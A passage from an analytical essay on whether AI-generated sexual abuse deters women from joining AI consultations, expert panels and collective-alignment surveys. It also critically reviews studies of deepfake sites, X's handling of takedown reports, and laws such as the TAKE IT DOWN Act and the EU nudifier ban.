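In the American consultation on AI models that anyone can download, 81 of the 241 individuals stayed anonymous. In Australia, 47 of 161 did, according to the paper's table. (Its text gives 81, probably repeating the American figure by mistake.) Roughly three in ten individuals were therefore able to comment without exposing themselves. The Australian government's published response took up suggestions from one anonymous individual, as well as from the software company Salesforce and an insurance association.

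People leave out their names for many reasons. The anonymous Americans strongly favoured open-source AI, so some may have been developers who did not want to speak for their employers. The figures do not link their anonymity to fear of abuse.

Anonymity also makes it harder to find out who is missing. Canada's report breaks down its respondents by sector, age and province, but not by sex. Colombia's form had questions on sex, ethnicity and disability, but Aaronson and Moreno analyse the answers by sector and expertise. Governments would have to publish how many women answer AI consultations before anyone could study whether abuse keeps women out of them.

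The Canadian age figures are only slightly more useful. Of the 3,146 people who stated an age group or declined to, fewer than 4 per cent were under 25. Chilling could be one reason, since younger people were more easily chilled in Penney's survey, but they may also have been less likely to hear about a consultation run by an industry ministry, or less interested in questions about commercialisation and infrastructure. None of the 26 questions was about harassment or fake images, although three concerned safety and public trust.

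Publicity probably affects who responds far more than abuse does. The American consultation drew about one response for every million people. Officials announced it in speeches at Washington think tanks and in the government's official journal, and Aaronson and Moreno conclude that those who answered were mostly insiders. Colombia gave people nine days to respond. Under Bethlehem's formula, any kind of selection can cause large errors when participation is this rare, and selection by who heard about the consultation is very strong.

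Losing some commenters also matters more than losing others. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran (2026) compared 2,664 comments on 40 potential US regulations. Among comments of equal length, those from businesses contained less evidence, while those from universities, civil society and government cited significantly more research and legal sources. According to *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark for AI tools that help people comment on regulations, individuals are the most numerous commenters on US rules, but they spread their attention over every kind of concern. 63 per cent of industry's comments focused on economics, and regulators can engage more easily with such a concentrated message.

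If this is right, a consultation would lose more when abuse silences a researcher at a university or charity than when it silences a typical member of the public. Such a researcher can also contribute with less exposure than most people, because an organisation can submit her work under its own name. The regulator would still get the evidence, though she would lose the credit for it.

Even people who respond may have little influence. Colombia published its final plan six days after the consultation closed, with the same structure as the draft. Canada used several language models to sort more than 64,600 answers into themes, and people checked the results. The summary did not show how many respondents held each view, according to BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation*. In BetaKit's keyword count, 35.6 per cent of entries mentioned economic benefits and 34.6 per cent mentioned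 harms. Such a summary could omit a concern that only a few hundred people raised, even if no one who shared it had been frightened into silence.

### Expert panels

Experts who advise governments usually appear by name, often with a photograph and biography. The most prominent advisory body is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the United Nations set up to report each year on AI's risks and opportunities. It has 19 women and 21 men, according to the UN, which chose them from more than 2,600 applicants and made gender balance one of its criteria.

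This near-equality is good evidence that an organiser can fill a visible panel with qualified women, but almost no evidence about whether abuse deters women from applying. If fear of abuse had stopped 60 of 600 women from applying, the UN would still have had 540 women for 19 places, and the panel would have looked the same. Those 60 might have differed from the rest, for example by being younger or having been targeted before. Data on the applicants would be better evidence than the panel's membership, but the UN gives only the total number of applicants and how many countries they came from.

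One of the panel's two chairs is Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate who has endured years of online abuse. Her case shows that abuse does not always keep women out of such roles. But she is very unusual, as members of a panel that accepts one or two applicants in a hundred will tend to be.

Panels can be less balanced when organisers pay less attention to who is on them. The 28 members of Canada's AI strategy task force came from universities, companies and other organisations. According to BetaKit, an open letter criticised the task force for a lack of diversity and a perceived slant towards industry. Those complaints concern the minister's choice of members and don't show that online abuse deterred women from taking part.

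Abuse may limit people's participation after they are appointed, as in the case of Nina Jankowicz. A count of a panel's members at its launch would not show who later resigned or became more cautious in meetings.

### Campaign groups

A campaign needs a few people to speak in public, while others can write briefings, raise money or draft amendments out of public view. This arrangement would suit the young Danish and Dutch women who told researchers they wanted to influence politics from the background. It also means that the sex of a campaign's spokespeople is weak evidence of who does its work.

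Campaigners seem to have become more active on AI-generated abuse itself. More than 100 campaigners and organisations backed Asato's lawsuit against xAI (Newswav, *More than 100 campaigners and organisations back MP suing Elon Musk's xAI*). Jankowicz also became active again after her months of silence, and her role at the American Sunlight Project is about as public as the one she lost.

Some of this activity comes from people who only fear becoming targets. The head of a group that campaigns against disinformation told PoliticsHome that British MPs were "waking up" to deepfakes as they realised that they were vulnerable themselves. Several MPs planned to say more about the subject. Men also have reason to worry, as a fake video had shown the Conservative MP George Freeman defecting to another party. Indirect exposure can therefore raise participation, at least among politicians who already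 have a platform.

Campaigners can also set up their own consultation when they dislike the official one. The open letter about Canada's task force, which also criticised the short comment period, led to a rival public consultation.

### Publics chosen by sampling

Consulting a sample of the population offers participants the best protection from abuse, because organisers can recruit a balanced group whose members never appear in public. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,002 American adults to suggest and vote on principles for a chatbot. The organisers matched the sample to the adult population by age, gender, income and region, collected no names, and identified people only by random numbers. Fear of being targeted with a nudifier seems unlikely to keep anyone away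 from such a survey.

The project screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with friends or family, because a trial without this filter had produced poor data. The filter may have changed which women took part. Women in Pew's survey had heard less about chatbots than men, so the filter probably excluded more women than men, and recruiters would have replaced the excluded women with women who knew more about AI. The researchers did not analyse votes by group, partly for privacy, so the paper does not show whether women wanted different principles.

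Participants cast 38,252 votes. Software sorted the voters by opinion into two groups and scored each principle by multiplying the share who agreed in one group by the share who agreed in the other. Principles needed a score of about 0.72 to be included. The rule protects a minority large and united enough to form one of the groups, because its disagreement lowers the score. Targets of abuse would probably be spread across both groups, so the rule would not protect them in this way.

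Their absence could still matter for a principle close to the threshold. Suppose a tenth of each group have been targets of abuse, and all of these targets want chatbots to refuse to write sexual stories about real people. If 84 per cent of the others agree, support in each group is 85.6 per cent, so the score is 0.856 × 0.856, or 0.73, and the principle gets in. Without the targets, the score is 0.84 × 0.84, or 0.71, and it fails. The median score in the real exercise was 0.70, so many principles were probably near the threshold, though targets and other people would have differed on few of them.

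Huang and colleagues trained one chatbot on principles drawn from public input and another on Anthropic's own principles. The first showed less bias on all nine social dimensions they tested. This supports the idea that public input can affect a model, but the study did not test how the model would change if a group were missing from the public consulted.

OpenAI ran a similar exercise with about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants ranked chatbot answers, and OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared the rankings with the company's written rules for its models. People agreed with the rules about 80 per cent of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience. Targets of sexual fakes may hold strong views on sexual content, so the choice of participants matters there.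 OpenAI adopted some changes based on the responses and set others aside, so the company kept the final decision.

A later analysis shows how a balanced sample can still lose a small group's views. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) turned the same participants' opinions into criteria for a good answer to each of 986 prompts. About 17 people judged each prompt. If one participant in twenty had been a target of abuse, about 42 per cent of the prompts would have had no such person among their judges. The researchers also made a short version with at most four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt, which they acknowledge often reflects the dominant views among participants. They also published the full set, so others can look for minority opinions that the short version dropped.

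Samples of the public can also be unrepresentative. OpenAI funded teams to test ways of consulting the public. According to its *Democratic inputs to AI grant program update*, some teams found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and most struggled to recruit people with poor access to digital technology. If abuse had made some women avoid online surveys, it would add to this optimism, but the teams' finding can be explained without it.

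### Would policy tilt?

One argument is that women are warier of AI than men, so rules made with fewer women would be more permissive. Pew's figures suggest this effect could be small. If 68 per cent of women and 58 per cent of men think AI is advancing too quickly, then so does 63 per cent of a public with equal numbers of women and men. Removing a tenth of the women at random lowers the figure to 62.7 per cent, and removing all of them lowers it to 58 per cent, which is still a majority. A general loss of women would therefore seldom reverse a decision about the pace of AI, though it could matter on questions that divide people more evenly.

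The better argument, for which Huang and colleagues cite earlier work, is that the people a technology harms most are well placed to recognise its harms. One person can change the result of a consultation or a panel by reporting something that nobody else knew. After X rejected Asato's complaint about the images, she found that she had "nowhere else" to go, because Ofcom can't investigate individual cases. Someone who had only read the law might not have noticed how much this gap matters. Asato now argues for a body that would take up such cases and collect evidence from several platforms.

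Small bodies lose first-hand knowledge of AI-generated abuse more easily than large ones. Suppose that one potential member in fifty has experienced it. A randomly chosen panel of 40 has a 55 per cent chance of including at least one of these people. If half of them stay away, the chance falls to about a third. A consultation with 11,300 responses would still include more than a hundred from people with this experience, though a summary might overlook what they wrote. On this reasoning, abuse would do most harm to small, visible expert groups, and organisers could undo much of that harm by inviting a few people who have been targeted to give evidence, in private if they prefer.

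Other people can also speak for victims. While Parliament was debating the Online Safety Bill, Baroness Kidron and other peers proposed an advocacy body for children, according to PoliticsHome. Parliament did not accept the proposal. Lawmakers had heard a similar idea years before Grok made pictures of Asato, so a shortage of victims' testimony can't fully explain why no such body exists.

Sceptics can also point to older causes. Women make up 22 per cent of the world's AI workforce and hold under 14 per cent of its executive posts, according to figures cited in *The Gender Code* (Cupać, 2025). If abuse drove out a tenth of these women and none of the men, women's share of the workforce would fall to about 20 per cent, so most of the gap would have existed without the abuse. The Dais' *Submission to the consultation on Canada's renewed AI strategy* accordingly asks for more women in AI research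 and smaller pay gaps. But hiring, education and pay are not wholly separate from abuse. If women avoid workplaces where they expect sexual harassment, as the studies of job applicants suggest, some of the older gap is itself a chilling effect, though one that predates generative AI.

How fully AI rules address women also depends on which institution writes them. Cupać found that UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics includes detailed policies on gender, the OECD's principles mention gender once, and the G7's 2023 principles and code of conduct do not mention it. Abuse of participants is unlikely to explain these differences. UNESCO works on education and culture and has long treated gender equality as part of its job, while the OECD and G7 are mainly concerned with economic policy.

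British policy on sexual fakes has moved towards what targets want, the opposite of the tilt that the argument predicts. The government has made it a crime to create such images and plans to ban nudifiers, and Hello Rayo's *Lowestoft MP speaks alongside other women on deepfake images* credits Asato with a pivotal role in securing the promised ban. But this campaigning may have hidden a loss elsewhere, because a legislator who spends a year fighting over images of herself has less time for AI in hiring, welfare or war. A tilt would be easier to find in those subjects, where women have the same reasons to fear exposure but no comparable campaign to draw them in.

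Organisers could test some of this with little effort. The UN could publish the sex of everyone who applied to its panel and of anyone who turned down a place. Governments could ask respondents confidentially whether fear of harassment made them withhold their names or leave anything out. Neither measure would reach people who never thought of taking part, so researchers would also need to ask women working on AI which invitations they had refused, and why.

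## Tests of laws and removal rules

If people start taking part again after a law protects them from abuse, fear was probably part of what had kept them away. Laws can therefore test for a chilling effect as well as reduce one. If people still stay away, the result is harder to interpret, because fear may never have been the reason, or the law may not have reduced the danger.

### A hypothetical harassment law

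*When Law Frees Us to Speak* (Citron and Penney, 2019) reports a survey on how Americans would react to a new law against online harassment. Penney ran it in March 2015 on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. He removed incomplete, rushed and repeated responses, leaving 1,212 of the original 1,296. These came from 608 women, 600 men and four people who skipped the gender question. Respondents imagined that the government had introduced tough civil and criminal penalties for posting anything online with intent to harass or intimidate another person, then said whether the law would make them more or less likely to do various things online.

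The table gives results for four activities. The third column is the remainder, assuming everyone answered. The last column shows how much more favourable women's answers were than those of otherwise similar men.

| Activity | "No impact" or more likely | Less likely | Women compared with men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending time online | 87% | 13% | +0.15 |
| Speaking or writing about certain topics | 62% | 38% | +0.07 (not significant) |
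| Sharing content they had made | 67% | 33% | +0.12 |
| Contributing to social networks | 56% | 44% | +0.15 |

Citron and Penney conclude that the law would do more to encourage online activity than to chill it. The published percentages don't establish this, because they combine people whom the law would encourage with people whom it would not affect. The remaining percentages are also large for a law that forbids only harassment. Some of the 38 per cent may have been thinking of hostile posts they would no longer write, but that is less likely to explain why 44 per cent would contribute less to social networks.

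The figures in the last column come from a regression that holds age, education, income, internet habits and privacy concerns constant. If each possible answer is one step on a scale, a figure of 0.15 is equivalent to 15 in every hundred women choosing an answer one step higher than similar men. The figures show only that women reacted more favourably than men, though Citron and Penney take them to mean that women would engage more under the law. If the average man expected to contribute a good deal less to social networks, the average woman may have expected to contribute slightly less. Separate percentages for women and men would show whether women expected to engage more, but the paper doesn't give them.

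People with stronger privacy concerns reacted less favourably on all four measures. Citron and Penney infer that women mostly did not have such concerns about the law. The regression can't show that, because it compares women with equally concerned men.

The answers are also predictions about a hypothetical law, made years before nudifiers became common, and people can say they would post more without doing so. The analysis doesn't separate people who had been harassed from everyone else, and it misses anyone whom abuse had driven off the internet, because the respondents were doing paid tasks on a website. Citron and Penney extend their conclusion to laws on intimate images by argument, and they say this step needs further research.

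Unlike deterrence theorists, they think victims take a law as a sign that the public values their contributions, which makes them bolder. If so, women could return as soon as they heard about a law, before it had reduced any abuse. One of their examples is Holly Jacobs, a target of NCII who stopped using a pseudonym with the press in 2012 and founded the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, a campaign group. But only three American states had criminalised NCII when her colleague Mary Anne Franks wrote the first model law against it. Jacobs seems to have come forward to get laws passed, which looks more like mobilisation than the effect of a law.

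### Whether the laws chill speech too

Many civil libertarians object that harassment laws themselves chill lawful speech. Citron and Penney reply that their survey found little sign of this. They accept that 69 per cent of respondents said the law would make them "more careful" about what they said in certain contexts, but suggest that more care may be welcome at a time of extreme rhetoric and disinformation.

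This part of the reply fits badly with Penney's own conformity theory, which counts blander talk as a chilling effect. If abuse chills people by making them think twice before posting, a statute that makes them think twice does too. Citron and Penney's better argument is that harassment also silences people. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American civil-liberties group, accepted in January 2015 that harassment damages its targets' freedom of speech, though Citron and Penney say that most such groups resist the idea. If both harassment and laws against it can suppress speech, the case for a law depends on whether it frees more speech than it suppresses, and a survey about one hypothetical law can't measure that.

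The same dispute now surrounds laws on nudifiers. In July 2026 xAI sued to block a ban in Minnesota. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, has no sympathy for the company or for nudifiers, but argues that the law is far too broad and clearly unconstitutional. He adds that such a law does not help form social norms, which directly challenges Citron and Penney's theory. If a court strikes down the ban, women may conclude that the law won't protect them.

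### The rules in December 2026

The main American law is the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. It makes publishing NCII a federal crime, whether the images are real or AI-generated. Since 19 May 2026, after a year to prepare, platforms have also had to provide a reporting process and remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply* (2026). They must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove known copies. These requirements apply to public websites and apps that mainly host users' content, and to those that regularly publish NCII, according to the National Law Review.

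The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, enforces the removal duty. A platform that breaks it faces civil penalties of $53,088 per violation, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). The FTC (2026) has opened a website where victims can complain about platforms that ignore them. It has also warned twelve companies that offer nudifiers because they gave people no way to request the removal of images from their sites. It did not object to their offering nudifiers. The removal duty does not cover a fake that a man makes and keeps on his own computer, because it is not on any platform.

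TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026) reports that the Justice Department has also acted against publishers, seizing several domains in June.

In Britain, the Online Safety Act of 2023 requires platforms to assess and reduce the risk that users will encounter illegal content, and Ofcom began enforcing those duties in March 2025. The British government has also announced a 48-hour limit for removing NCII.

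The EU has gone further by banning nudifiers themselves. The European Parliament approved the ban in June as part of a wider revision of the EU's AI law (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026), and the ban took effect on 2 December (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). It forbids anyone to sell, supply or use an AI system that makes realistic images of an identifiable person's "intimate parts", or of the person in sexually explicit activities, without explicit consent. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky (*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). General-purpose image tools can stay on the market if they have adequate safeguards, such as detection of abusive requests (Kitson, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026).

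The wording may not cover fakes of women in underwear, like the one of Giorgia Meloni, or in bikinis, like many of the Grok pictures, because these might not show intimate parts. It is too early to know how courts will read the phrase, or whether the ban reduces abuse.

### After MrDeepFakes closed

Agora's audit found that legislators were no less exposed in EU countries with deepfake laws, but it did not compare the same places before and after a law. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2025) made that kind of comparison for the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The House of Representatives passed the bill on 28 April 2025, which made its signature almost certain. A week later MrDeepFakes shut down, saying that a critical service provider had cut it off. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro tracked weekly posts from November 2024 to September 2025 on 4chan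 and two large pornography sites, which they call A and B to avoid sending them visitors.

A simple count before and after would mislead if the sites were growing anyway. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro therefore built a synthetic control, which is an estimate of what would have happened without the bill and the closure. For each site they took a weighted average of sections that were not devoted to fakes, choosing the weights so that the average closely matched the deepfake section before 28 April. The estimated effect in week t is

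Y(t) − [w₁X₁(t) + w₂X₂(t) + …]

where Y is the number of posts in the deepfake section, each X is the number in another section, and the weights w are never negative and add up to 1. If the average predicts 1,000 posts in a week and users make 1,700, the estimated effect is 700.

The table shows the average weekly difference after the bill passed. To find out how unusual each difference was, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro repeated the calculation for the other sections, as if each had been the one affected. The p-value is the share of sections that departed from their predictions at least as sharply.

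| Site and section | Measure | Weekly difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, fakes and AI | Posts | +737 | 0.04 |
| A, fakes and AI | Newly active contributors | +111 | 0.04 |
| B, AI-generated | Posts | +103 | 0.02 |
| B, AI-generated | Newly active contributors | +11 | 0.02 |
| B, fakes | Posts | +17 | 0.54 |
| B, celebrities | Posts | −65 | 0.17 |
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294 | 0.10 |

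Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro could compare only ten sections of 4chan, so the lowest p-value they could have obtained there was 0.10. They read the opening posts of 1,000 threads from the site's request board and found that 86 per cent asked for sexual fakes. Most targets seemed to be private individuals, such as girlfriends, wives, co-workers and classmates.

No section had a statistically significant fall. This is good evidence that the bill and the closure did not cause a large drop in fakes on these sites. The evidence that they caused a rise is much weaker, although the paper states in places that they did.

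The bill and the closure came a week apart, so the design can't separate their effects. People who had used MrDeepFakes would have looked for another site whatever Congress did, but they probably don't account for the whole increase. Site A alone had an extra 111 newly active contributors a week for 23 weeks, or about 2,560 in total, while MrDeepFakes had only 1,880 contributors in its entire history. Some of the 2,560 may have been people who had previously only watched, or old members of site A returning after two months of silence.

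The timing also makes it harder to attribute the change to the bill. Activity on site A began to diverge from its synthetic control in mid-March, around the deadline for platforms to submit risk assessments under Britain's Online Safety Act. 4chan was also offline from 14 to 25 April, just before the bill passed.

Better AI tools, rather than the law, could also explain the increase. The method assumes that without the law, the deepfake section would have kept growing in step with the others, but sections for ordinary photographs and films would not benefit from better image generators in the same way. On site B, the increase occurred only in the section for AI-generated material, which can include pictures of invented people. The section for fakes of real people showed no reliable change.

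The closure still probably did not reduce the total number of fakes being posted. MrDeepFakes averaged about 130 posts a week over its seven years, and site A alone gained more than five times that, though a post on one site may contain much more than a post on another. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro compare this to 2018, when Congress passed laws against sex trafficking and two large sites for sex advertisements closed. Advertisements on foreign sites increased within months.

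Moving a fake to another site may still help the target. A fake on an obscure forum does less harm than the same fake under a woman's own post on X, where her colleagues will see it. A count of posts can't measure this improvement.

The study also ended more than seven months before the 48-hour duty began, so it tests the announcement of the law and the threat of prosecution but not compulsory removal. Removal may have little effect on these sites, because Site A does not appear to honour any takedown requests and 4chan's threads usually disappear within days anyway. The duty could matter far more on large social networks, which have more to lose from a fine.

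### Reporting a fake to X

An experiment on X suggests that legal pressure affects a large platform. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, generated nude pictures of five fictitious women and checked that the faces matched no real person. They posted each picture ten times from new accounts, then reported 25 of the 50 posts through X's form for non-consensual nudity and the other 25 through its form for copyright infringement. American copyright law requires platforms to remove infringing material promptly once they receive a valid notice, but at the time no federal law required them to remove non-consensual intimate imagery.

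X removed all 25 pictures reported for copyright infringement, taking 20 hours on average and at most 25, and temporarily suspended the five accounts that had posted them. Over three weeks, it removed none of the pictures reported as non-consensual nudity and did not contact or penalise the accounts that had posted them.

X handled all the copyright reports about any one woman within minutes of each other, so it is safer to treat the 50 reports as five copyright decisions and five nudity decisions than as 50 independent tests. If X acted on 45 per cent of nudity reports, it would still ignore five out of five about one time in twenty, so the experiment doesn't prove that X ignored every such report. But if the choice of form had made no difference, a five-to-none split in favour of copyright reports would occur only once in 252 times.

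The two forms differed in more than the law behind them. X's nudity form asked for official identification, which an invented woman can't have, so X may have discarded some reports for that reason. The pictures averaged only eight views, and X might have acted faster on a fake that was spreading. Still, X rejected Jess Asato's complaint, which suggests that complaints from real and prominent targets could fail too.

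Copyright law is a poor remedy for most targets, as *A Law of One's Own* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues. The copyright in a photograph usually belongs to whoever took it, so a woman may have no claim over a fake made from a picture someone else took of her. To file a complaint with X, she would also have to let it pass her full name, email address and street address to the person who posted the image, even if he is an abuser she fears.

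Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, people don't need to own the copyright to a picture to have it removed. The Act may also help with copies, because it requires platforms to look for identical ones. In the experiment's pilot tests, getting one copy of a picture removed left identical copies online, even on the same account. Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* describes a check of the reporting forms on 16 apps and platforms in the week before the deadline. Having a form doesn't guarantee removal, though, since X already had one when it ignored all 25 nudity reports. Repeating the experiment under the new law would test it much better than checking forms.

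Lead researcher Qiwei Li told Hindi (2026), in *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?*, that "legal pressure works", but that a rule demanding fast removal could also bring down other material. Platforms risk a fine if they hesitate over a report, so they have a reason to remove lawful pictures when in doubt. Abusers might exploit this by filing false reports against a woman's own photographs. Li also points out that the law still leaves survivors to find the images, report them, and start again when they reappear on another site. If that work is what exhausts people, faster removal may bring few of them back.

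### Measuring who comes back

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro measured what abusers did, and Li and colleagues measured what a platform did. To learn whether protection restores participation, researchers would have to measure what the potential targets did before and after a rule changed. Comparing women with men would remove trends that affect both, and comparing places with and without the rule would remove trends that affect women everywhere:

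effect = (women's change − men's change) with the rule − (women's change − men's change) without it

Suppose the share of women who post a photograph of themselves each month rises by six percentage points where the rule applies, and men's share rises by two. Elsewhere, women's share rises by three points and men's by two. Women's increase exceeds men's by four points where the rule applies and by one point elsewhere, so the estimated effect of the rule is 4 − 1, or three points. If a platform applies the rule worldwide, women in the comparison countries will benefit too, and the estimate will be too low.

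The sample would have to include women who had already left, because researchers can't observe anyone returning if they study only current users. They would also need to measure whether women knew about the rule and whether abuse fell. Without measuring abuse, they couldn't tell a law that failed to stop it from one that stopped it but brought nobody back.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act can help compare the two explanations of how laws work, because its criminal penalties and its removal duty began a year apart. If women started posting more soon after the signing in May 2025, when fakes were still plentiful, that would support Citron and Penney's idea that the law's message matters. If they waited until platforms were removing fakes quickly after May 2026, deterrence would be the better explanation. The Grok episode would complicate the comparison, because it happened between the two dates and gave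 women on X a new reason to post less.

A randomised experiment would avoid some of these problems. Researchers could tell half of a group of women about the 48-hour duty and offer them help with removing any fakes, then invite the whole group to do something public, such as joining a panel on AI or signing a consultation response. If 20 per cent of the women would normally accept, the study would need about 1,100 women in each half to have a good chance of detecting a rise to 25 per cent. It should also offer an anonymous task, such as rating chatbot answers. If fear of exposure holds women back, the offer of protection should increase acceptance of the public task much more than acceptance of the anonymous one.

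The study should record the women's opinions as well as how many accept. If all the targets have left, reweighting can't recover their views, but the opinions of those who return would show what the feedback had been missing.
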